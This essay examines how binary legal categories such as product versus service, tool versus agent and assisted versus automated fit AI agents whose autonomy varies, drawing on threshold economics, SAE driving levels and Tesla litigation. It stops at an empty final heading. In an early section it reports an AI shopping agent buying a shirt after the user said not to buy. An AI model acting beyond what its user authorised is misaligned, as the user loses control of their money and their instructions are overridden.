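# Binary legal categories and AI systems whose autonomy comes in degrees

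## What the legal categories decide, and how AI autonomy comes in degrees

A binary legal category is a classification with two possible outcomes, each with its own duties. For example, the law classifies what a company sells as a product or a service, and the people who work for it as employees or contractors. Courts, legislators and regulators rely on such categories because people need to know in advance which duties apply to them, and because a judge must rule for one side or the other.

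AI systems fit these categories badly. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages or buying goods, rather than only answering questions. Some AI agents wait for a person to confirm each step, others run for most of an hour on one instruction, and a single system can often do either. Graded autonomy is independence from human direction that varies by degree, both between systems and between settings of one system. When a court applies a binary category to graded autonomy, some degree of autonomy has to serve as the threshold at which a system moves from one category to the other.

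### What turns on each pair

In many legal systems, whether something counts as a product or a service decides what an injured person has to prove. Makers of products face strict liability, which means they are liable for harm from a defect without proof that they were careless. Providers of services are usually liable only for negligence, meaning harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Someone whose toaster sets fire to the kitchen has to show that the toaster had a defect and that the defect started the fire, while someone whose accountant botches a tax return has to show that a careful accountant would have done better. The difference could be large for software, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how much care it took. But it is smaller in much of the United States, where a person who challenges a product's whole design usually has to show that a reasonable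 alternative design existed, which is close to arguing negligence.

Classing an AI system as a tool or a legal agent determines whose act it is when the system does something. A legal agent is a person or company with authority to act for another, the principal, and to bind it. What a person does with a tool is that person's own act, so the question of authority doesn't arise. In a case from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 and not to buy it, but the AI agent orders one anyway. If the AI agent is a tool, the user placed the order, though by mistake. If a court treated it like a legal agent, it would have exceeded its authority, and the user would owe nothing unless the user's own conduct had given the retailer good reason to think the AI agent was authorized to buy. A human agent who oversteps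 can end up paying the retailer. Software has no money and can't be sued, so the loss would have to fall on the retailer or the company that supplied the AI agent.

An AI agent's developer may have interests of its own. It can configure a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer, through instructions the user never sees. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that this does not match the clean delegation from principal to agent that agency law presumes. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals".

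Whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor affects both the firm's liability for the worker's wrongs and what it owes the worker. Vicarious liability is the liability of one party, typically an employer, for wrongs that another commits. It generally covers employees acting in the course of their work but not independent contractors. Firms also owe employees a minimum wage, overtime pay and the other protections of employment law. To classify a worker, courts give great weight to how much control the firm has over the work, which is a matter of degree. Wages and overtime are not at issue for software, but the distinction matters for AI because courts have long experience applying it to workers with widely varying degrees of independence, and because vicarious liability is an obvious candidate for firms whose AI agents cause harm.

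Whether a system counts as assisted or automated affects whether the human or the maker is responsible. A driver whose car helps with the steering is still the driver, and a manager who glances at a software ranking before hiring someone has still made the hire. Once a system counts as automated, responsibility shifts towards the company that built or deployed it. Greater independence can therefore increase the responsibility of the firm that made a machine, even though it reduces the responsibility of a firm that hires a worker.

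### One purchasing assistant at five settings

Imagine a purchasing assistant that a user can run in any of five ways.

| Setting | What the software does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Recommends a shirt | Finds it, orders it and pays |
| Fill the basket | Puts the shirt in the retailer's basket | Checks out and pays |
| Buy on approval | Prepares the order and pays after a confirmation | Confirms this purchase |
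| Buy within a limit | Picks and pays for any shirt under $30 | Sets the limit beforehand |
| Buy unasked | Infers that the user needs shirts, negotiates with sellers and pays | Finds out afterwards |

The software can be identical in every row. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrate this with a research assistant. They keep the model, its tools, its computer and the user's request the same, and sketch how the assistant would behave as the user's role shrinks from running the whole job to watching it. They treat autonomy as a design decision. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, also holds that autonomy depends on how a system is configured, not on the tools it can reach. The coding agent Claude Code, for example, has a mode that skips requests for permission.

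Some of these rows already describe real products. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal AI agents, Dots, pay for things. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or Face ID, and the approval creates a record of what the user allowed. This puts ChatGPT Wallet in the row for buying on approval. OpenAI predicts that users will later be able to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, category or time (quoted in Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Visa and OpenAI had outlined similar controls in June, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments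 infrastructure* (2026).

Moving from approval to a limit is a small engineering change. The user changes a setting, and the payment system checks a rule instead of waiting for a fingerprint. The provider need not change the model or release anything new. In law, however, this is probably the biggest step in the table. A user who approves a purchase has agreed to a particular shirt at a particular price, so it is easy to call the assistant a tool and the purchase "assisted". With a limit, no human has agreed to the particular shirt. The purchase rests on authority that the user gave in advance, as people do with legal agents, and it can fairly be called "automated". Consumer protection statutes also become hard to apply at this point because, as The Regulatory Review notes, they are written for a human buyer who receives the disclosures and exercises judgment before paying.

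Designers of payment systems have made the same distinction. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a signed record called the Cart Mandate records a user's explicit approval of specific items. Another, the Intent Mandate, sets the conditions under which an AI agent may buy when the user is absent. A later specification of AP2 has a Checkout Mandate and a linked Payment Mandate, which the parties can produce as evidence in a dispute.

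Without such records, outsiders often cannot tell which setting was on, and a court would have to establish that before it could classify the assistant by its setting. A bank may see what an AI agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, a problem that bankers discussed at a conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The retailer in the shirt case, as Fortune explains, may receive a valid access token based on a permission the user gave weeks earlier, while today's instruction not to buy stays inside the AI provider's systems. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require certain AI agents to act under documented, limited and revocable authority and to keep real-time records. It would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

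### Autonomy, capability and consequence

An AI agent's autonomy, capability and consequence are separate quantities. Autonomy is how far the agent operates without its user, capability is how well it performs, and consequence is how much harm follows if it gets something wrong. A more autonomous agent is therefore not necessarily more capable or more dangerous. Feng and colleagues observe that a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. If a program runs all day in the background unsupervised, it has a good deal of autonomy even if it can only call a calculator. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns this distinction into a procedure for organisations, which rate what an AI agent is technically able to do on one scale and what they allow it to do on another. The capability rating informs the permission without fixing it.

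Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found that the field had no standard way of classifying or measuring degrees of autonomy. Most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Anyone drafting a statute with an autonomy threshold would have no agreed unit for it.

An AI system's actions can also be highly autonomous without being risky, or risky without being very autonomous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to score the actions of AI agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and, separately, for risk. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores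 are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but a legal threshold based on autonomy alone would cover the health checks and miss the riskier handling of chemicals. The same problem arises with the purchasing assistant, which can do much less damage by reordering dishwasher tablets unasked than by buying a used car with the user's approval.

### How much independence people grant

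Anthropic's February 2026 study is also among the most detailed public measurements of how much independence people give AI agents at work. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. On the company's public API, which other businesses use to build on Claude, they could see only isolated tool calls (single actions, such as running a piece of code), and they took a random sample of 998,481. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting it by hand.

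The median uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas improved capability alone should have produced jumps, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed. The company acknowledges that duration is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a faster model finishes sooner without being any less autonomous.

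The figures on approval bear more directly on the law. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to supervising and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, although experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Either way, users of the same product gradually move from approving actions to letting them run, and no single event marks the change for a regulator to use as a threshold.

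On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. The human involvement shares are better read as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, though the researchers could also have missed later reviews in customers' own systems. The data cover only one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering.

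Evidence from outside the company also suggests that AI agents are getting more access. Stein catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something in the world, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Download counts don't measure whether anyone ran the tools or how much supervision the agents had. Nor does wide access mean that agents act on their own initiative. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents wide access to their own machines and found that the agents rarely acted without instructions, though technical faults may partly explain this.

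The evidence on shopping is thinner. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy EY, 10% of people said they had used AI agents to buy products and 11% said they let AI refill a basket and pay. These are self-reports, and some may describe fairly ordinary subscriptions. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found some consumers comfortable with an AI agent that fills the basket but not with one that pays. They also expected the AI platform to take responsibility for a mistaken purchase. Under the tool category, however, the purchase is by default the user's own.

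Users can only choose among the settings that a product offers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial AI agents and found that they tended to offer only constant permission requests or automated review by another AI system, which users could not always control. Constant requests tire people, and in interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that time and fatigue affected how closely they watched. If a tired user confirms every purchase, the records show that the user approved each one, but in practice the assistant is buying almost as it likes.

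### Rules and standards

Legislators can regulate the purchasing assistant with a bright-line rule or a standard. A bright-line rule sets a test in advance that depends on a few easily checked facts, such as whether a human approved every purchase. A standard might require the provider to take reasonable care to keep purchases within what the user wanted, and courts would decide afterwards, case by case, what that means. The provider can check from its own logs whether it complies with the rule. It also knows exactly where the rule's threshold lies, which affects what it builds. Under the standard, it may not know whether it has complied until somebody sues.

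Anthropic argues that requiring humans to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that policy should focus on whether people can effectively monitor an AI agent and intervene. In legal terms, Anthropic prefers a standard to a rule, and the rule would slow down its own product. Anthropic's figures on interruptions lend the argument some support in software engineering, where people can run the code and see whether it works. But Anthropic acknowledges that checking an AI agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Supervision from a distance is harder to rely on in those fields, and a payment that has already gone through is harder to test than a piece of code.

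## How a legal threshold changes what firms build

A firm that knows where a threshold lies can design its product to stay below it. Whether this is profitable depends on how much the firm would lose by limiting the product, how much the legal duty costs, and how easily the firm could fake compliance. A small numerical model shows how these three factors interact.

### A firm choosing how much autonomy to sell

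Suppose a firm sells a purchasing assistant and chooses its autonomy, a, on a scale from 0 (the assistant asks before every step) to 1 (it never asks). The firm's profit is V(a) = 100a − 50a². The first term is what customers pay for autonomy, and the second is the cost of mistakes and refunds, which grows faster as autonomy rises. Without a legal threshold, profit rises until a = 1, where the firm earns 50. At a = 0.8 it earns 80 − 32 = 48, so the last fifth of the scale adds only 2.

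Now suppose legislators impose a duty, such as compulsory insurance, on any assistant with autonomy above 0.8. Complying costs the firm 10. The firm could also keep its fully autonomous assistant and fake the paperwork at a cost of 1.

| What the firm does | Actual autonomy | Profit without audits | Profit with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the threshold and performs the duty | 1 | 40 | 40 |
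| Redesigns the assistant | 0.8 | 48 | 48 |
| Fakes compliance | 1 | 49 | 46 |

Without audits, the firm fakes. An audit with an expected penalty of 3 (say, a one in ten chance of a fine of 30) makes faking worse than redesigning, so the firm redesigns. It doesn't buy the insurance in either case, though legislators may have hoped it would.

The audit works here only because redesigning is cheap. A firm six times as large, with every profit figure multiplied by six, would lose 12 by redesigning, so it would rather buy the required insurance for 10. But if faking and audits cost it the same as they cost the small firm, it would still rather fake, at a total cost of 4. It would buy the insurance only if the expected penalty exceeded 9.

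The model also predicts that no firm will stop just above the threshold. At a = 0.81 the small firm would earn about 48.2 before the duty and 38.2 after it, which is less than it would earn at 0.8 or at 1. If real firms behave like this, they should cluster just below a threshold and leave a gap just above it.

Suppose the legislators replace the threshold with a charge of 10a, which rises steadily with autonomy and doesn't jump at 0.8. The firm's profit becomes 90a − 50a², which is highest at a = 0.9. The firm gives up half as much autonomy as it did under the threshold, and it earns 40.5 after paying a charge of 9.

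One problem with the charge is that somebody has to measure autonomy along the whole scale, and no agreed unit exists. A threshold only requires knowing which side a product is on. Another problem is that lying can pay better. If the firm could pass off its fully autonomous assistant as one with no autonomy, it would earn 46 even with the audits, although understating autonomy by 0.1 saves only 1.

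Removing the jump is not enough either. Suppose the charge starts at zero at 0.8 and rises evenly to 10 at full autonomy. The firm would still stop at 0.8, because going to 1 would cost 10 and bring in 2, and any smaller increase would also cost more than it brought in. In the model, the firm's choice depends on how steeply the cost rises compared with the value of more autonomy, and a jump is the steepest rise possible.

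### Four ways to stay below a threshold

Suppose the duty applies to any assistant that buys things without human approval. To avoid it, a firm can change the design so that the assistant waits for a fingerprint before it pays. It can change only the description, by writing in the terms of service that the assistant "prepares" orders. Vehicle automation levels leave room for this, since they depend partly on what the manufacturer expects of the driver. The firm can also add a nominal human review that rarely changes the outcome, such as a contractor who clicks through hundreds of orders an hour. Or it can split the system into one program that picks a product and another that pays for it, and argue that neither buys anything on its own.

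A change of design may be what the legislators wanted. If a duty exists because assistants buy things people don't want, a firm might avoid it by adding an approval screen. When users cancel unwanted orders at that screen, the firm has reduced the risk, even if it added the screen to save money. A firm is gaming the threshold if it changes a system, its description or its paperwork to fall on the cheaper side without reducing the risk that the rule addresses. Adding the same approval screen would be gaming if users tapped "yes" to everything.

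Design documents can't show whether users actually check an AI assistant's orders. The share of orders that users cancel is some help, but a low share could mean either that users aren't looking or that the assistant rarely makes mistakes. A regulator could learn more by having the firm include deliberately wrong orders in a trial and count how many the users catch.

Some cases are awkward because the threshold measures the wrong thing. In Anthropic's data, for example, AI agents ran routine computer health checks that carried hardly any risk. An operator who made those checks wait for approval would reduce the agents' autonomy without making them much safer. This fits the definition of gaming, even though the operator has deceived nobody and the rule is at fault.

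### The French threshold at 50 employees

Economists have looked outside AI for a cluster of firms just below a legal threshold and a gap just above it. For many years a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected body that represents the staff), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. Using tax records, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many manufacturing firms with about 46 to 49 employees and unusually few with 50 to about 59. Above that range, the number of firms followed its usual pattern again, but at a lower level. Of the firms with exactly 49 employees, 12% had exactly 49 again the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

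From this distortion they estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. The cost jumps to about a fifth of one worker's wage when the firm hires its fiftieth employee and then grows with every further hire, whereas the duty in the model is flat. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These figures exclude any wider benefits of works councils or safer workplaces.

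Firms just below the threshold seemed to change more than their headcount, as annual hours per worker rose from around 1,650 to 1,710 and investment per worker spiked. Some businesses may have split into subsidiaries, but stand-alone firms also clustered below the threshold, so splitting can't be the whole explanation. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) fitted a model to French data and estimated that the regulation lowered innovation by about 5.4%. The loss was in incremental innovation, not radical breakthroughs, which makes sense if a small improvement would carry a firm only just past the threshold.

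All of this assumes that firms near the threshold were actually smaller, and many of them may not have been. The tax records contain headcounts reported by employers. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculated the same headcounts from social security records, which list every employee and are much harder to falsify. The spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than the social security records showed rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms with 50 employees, and under-reporting by exactly two jumped among firms with 51. Honest counting errors would not cluster at 49 in this way. The pattern continued, more faintly, in firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

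Lying about headcount also seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but hardly changed when the actual full-time workforce did, even though the legal duty depended on the actual workforce. Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could matter much, citing heavy fines and more than 2,000 inspectors. Askenazy and colleagues reply that those inspectors look for undeclared workers. The headcount on the tax return generally doesn't affect the tax due, so nobody fines a firm for getting it wrong, and unions looking for firms without a council often have only the declared number to rely on. This matches the case in the model where faking costs almost nothing and there is no audit.

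In the online appendix to a later version of their innovation paper, Aghion and colleagues defend the original finding. They point out that the social security records are also flawed, with up to 18% of the hours figures imputed and agency workers missing before 2018, and that Garicano and colleagues still found some break at 50 in those records. They add that the cost estimates rely mainly on firms well away from the threshold. When they extend the original model to allow firms to cheat at the risk of a fine, the estimated cost hardly changes.

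The spike also vanishes from the rebuilt headcount, which doesn't use hours, so the objection about hours is weaker than it looks. The point about firms far from the threshold is stronger, though those estimates also start from declared sizes. Under-reporting probably explains much of the spike at 49. How much firms really held back is still in dispute. Askenazy and colleagues found no sign that the firms that under-reported went on to grow more slowly than the others.

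A 2019 law has since softened the threshold by applying some duties, including profit sharing, only after a firm has exceeded it for five years in a row. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, expect this to weaken the motive for hiding a temporary rise in staff. They also suggest that the authorities could check firm sizes against the payroll data they already hold.

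Newer evidence from Finland points more clearly to real changes. Until 2009, Finnish firms whose annual capital depreciation exceeded €50,500 paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms just below. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, estimate that this reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18%, with a shortfall even among firms whose depreciation was more than eight times the threshold. A firm that holds back one year starts the next from a lower base, so the effect builds up. The numerical model leaves out this buildup because its firm decides only once. The researchers used data from before the higher rate was abolished to predict how firms would be distributed without it, and the prediction closely matched the distribution that appeared afterwards. They also estimate that the affected firms had about 10% less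 employment and value added, which would be hard to produce by creative accounting. However, that estimate depends on a new correction for firms that crossed the threshold after the abolition, and the standard method finds almost no effect.

### Jumps in the law, and the case for bright lines

The legal scholar Adam Kolber's terms "smooth" and "bumpy" describe the difference between the charge and the duty. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), which builds on his *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), a legal relationship is smooth when a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. The duty in the model is bumpy because moving from 0.80 to 0.81 raises the firm's legal costs from 0 to 10. Kolber accepts that the law has to draw difficult lines, but he objects to the dramatic consequences of falling just on the wrong side. He argues that courts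 could give people who barely cross into criminality sentences that better reflect their culpability.

A law can be smooth or bumpy whether it is a rule or a standard. The charge of 10a is a perfectly smooth rule. "Reasonable care" is a standard, but it can be very bumpy, because a developer who falls slightly short may owe full damages, while one who just meets it owes nothing. Replacing an autonomy threshold with a standard therefore may not remove the jump. It mostly makes the jump harder to locate, and so harder for firms to design around.

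The usual starting point for choosing between rules and standards is *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), which argues that rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out their content beforehand, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same question comes up often. Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 to apply each time, and a standard costs 100 to write and 10 to apply. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 100 cases. Payment approvals are very numerous and much alike, which favours a rule. For an unusual accident involving a new kind of AI agent, a standard may well be cheaper, especially if changes in the technology would soon make a rule obsolete.

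Kaplow also notes that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. This argument from predictability matters most to small firms without much legal help. Bright lines can also be cheap to enforce, because an inspector can check a setting or a log without working out what a careful firm would have done. They also treat like cases alike, since two firms with the same settings have the same duties regardless of their judge or the quality of their lawyers. Their weakness is that two nearly identical products on either side of the line get very different treatment.

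Firms can manipulate standards too. A regulator that sets the required level of care after seeing how firms behave can learn what compliance costs. But in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014), firms that are large relative to the market choose their behaviour to influence the standard, which they can't do with a rule fixed in advance. This is a serious point in favour of rules for AI, because a handful of companies develop the leading models.

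A rule that is easy to enforce only helps if someone enforces it. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) shows that when a state leaves a rule unenforced, firms get a fairly clear signal that they can break it to some extent without being punished. An unenforced standard gives a less clear signal, so some firms may keep complying because they can't be sure. French employers faced a clear threshold at 50 employees and could easily learn that nobody was checking the number on their tax returns.

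## Driver assistance or self-driving: vehicle automation law

Cars that can steer and brake for themselves fall into two legal groups: driver assistance, where the human is still the driver, and automated driving, where the system is. Regulators usually take the threshold between them from SAE J3016, a document that the engineering society SAE International first issued in 2014. Some proposals for regulating AI agents would copy its levels of automation.

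### The SAE levels

SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation. The descriptions below mostly follow the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the human does |
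|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or brakes and accelerates | Drives |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers, brakes and accelerates in some circumstances | Supervises all the time and is still the driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Takes over when the system asks |
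| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving in certain circumstances, with nobody on standby | Rides as a passenger in those circumstances |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

The main legal distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. On a motorway the two can look the same from outside, because the car keeps its lane and its distance in both. But at Level 2 the person has to watch the road and step in without a prompt, while at Level 3 they can look away until the system alerts them to take over. *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that people who are expected to pay attention are still driving. The usual rules about careless drivers then apply to them. If they are not driving, responsibility shifts towards the company that made the car.

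An SAE level describes the roles of the human and the system, and gives little information about how well the car drives. SAE defines each role by what the human or the system is expected to do under the design, "not necessarily" by what they actually do. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. In principle, a Level 2 system could crash less often than a competitor's Level 3 system. A manufacturer could move a system from Level 2 to Level 3 without making it drive better, by telling people they may look away and designing the handover to match. That would be reckless if the system drove poorly, but SAE's definitions would not prevent it.

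The level also depends on which feature is in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on another. Manufacturers have a lot of control over which side of the threshold their features fall on, because they decide what to expect of the driver.

### Uber's refusal to seek a permit

In 2016 California required a permit to test vehicles that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person", a definition quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*. According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, the permit cost $150 and 20 companies already had one. Permit holders had to give the state accident data and disengagement reports, which record how often a human takes control from the automated system.

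Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco on December 14, 2016 without a permit. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered it to stop the same day (Fortune, 2016), but Uber carried on. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, the head of Uber's self-driving programme argued that the cars fell outside the definition of an autonomous vehicle because they could not drive without a human monitor. He pointed out that Tesla's Autopilot, which also steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, needed no permit, and said that Uber was not trying to exploit a loophole.

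Uber's reading would have exempted most of the testing the permit rules were written for, since it took a car outside the rules if a human was present. Companies put a human in a test car because they don't yet trust the car to drive on its own. Levandowski's comparison with Tesla is harder to answer, because an Uber test car and a Tesla on Autopilot both needed somebody to watch the road.

Regulators can distinguish driver assistance from self-driving by what the company is trying to build. NHTSA's current order, for example, treats a prototype as an automated driving system if the developer intends the finished version to be one, whether or not a safety operator is present. Uber's cars would probably count under that definition, since the company was openly developing cars that could drive themselves.

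The DMV said it should not have issued the cars' registrations, because the paperwork did not mark them as test vehicles. Uber suspended the tests after a week. The following March it said it would apply for a permit after all, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017). The dispute ended without a court deciding whether Uber's reading of the law was right.

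### Tesla's classification in California

A test based on the finished product gives companies a reason to describe their plans modestly. In 2020 Tesla was trying out a feature for driving on city streets, sold as part of a package called "Full Self-Driving". According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla told the DMV in November that the software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones, among other things. In a December letter quoted by The Deep Dive, Tesla added that even the final release would stay at Level 2, and that it expected no changes that would shift responsibility for the whole driving task to the system.

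Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was meanwhile predicting Level 5 by the end of 2021. California DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021) contains the agency's notes from a March 2021 call in which it asked Tesla about this prediction. CJ Moore, a Tesla engineer, said that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. He said the cars would have to go one or two million miles between driver interventions to reach higher levels. The cars in the pilot had driven a total of about 153,000 miles with the feature.

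Moore was describing a measure of performance, and SAE's levels don't include one. It's a sensible condition for letting drivers look away, but Tesla set it and would decide when the cars had met it. In its follow-up letter, the DMV recorded Tesla's commitment to seek a permit if it developed features at Level 3 or above.

Until then, Tesla did not have to file disengagement reports on the feature. According to the DMV's notes, Tesla did track internally when the feature failed or was switched off, and Moore called these events "disengagements". The state required such reports from companies whose trained employees monitored the cars, whereas Tesla had its customers do much of the monitoring. The pilot had 753 employees and 71 other people in March 2021, but it soon grew, and by January 2022 customers were paying $12,000 for the software, according to TechYes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv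 autonomous vehicle letter*. By then the DMV had told a state senator that it was "revisiting" its view that the feature fell outside the testing programme.

The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) reported that safety experts wanted an end to Tesla's "word games and rule-skirting". But Level 2 was probably the right classification, because Tesla told its drivers to supervise, and a car that cannot respond to an emergency vehicle needs a supervisor. The weakness is in a rule that requires less information when untrained members of the public are watching the road than when professionals are.

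### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla's advertising gave customers a different impression. From May 2021 its website described a system that could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV, which licenses car manufacturers and dealers in the state, brought a case against both of Tesla's licences. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading, and the DMV adopted those findings in December (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

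Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The judge was not persuaded and wrote that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). Tesla had by then sued to reverse the ruling, accusing the DMV of having "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled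 it a false advertiser (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*).

The DMV argued that Tesla's advertising was misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla had been telling the DMV the same thing, and that classification had kept it out of the permit scheme. The ruling stopped Tesla from claiming one level of automation to its customers and another to its regulator, but it did not bring the feature under the testing rules. Tesla changed its wording without having to change the cars.

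Car buyers have had mixed results in court, while people injured in crashes have had more success. The Ninth Circuit overturned the certification of a buyers' class action over Tesla's self-driving claims, Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reported.

### The Benavides verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

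On a strict reading of the levels, this is an easy case, because Autopilot was a Level 2 system and McGee, the driver, wasn't looking at the road. Tesla argued that it should not have to pay for a distracted driver. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami nevertheless found Tesla 33% at fault, a figure reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury decided Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

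The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the blame. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla has to pay nearly three quarters of all the money awarded. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

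The verdict shows how a binary category can matter much less once a case reaches a jury. The label "Level 2" settled who was driving, but the jury still had to decide whether Tesla had designed the system badly, and it could divide the blame in any proportion. In Kolber's terms, dividing fault by percentage is fairly smooth. Punitive damages are much bumpier, because the whole sum depends on whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify any.

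In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court in Atlanta (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). In a July brief, the Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

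Tesla has since settled similar cases. One concerned a Model S on Autopilot that hit a fire engine in California in February 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The parties settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, so a jury did not weigh the name against the driver's duty to watch the road.

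### The federal crash-reporting order

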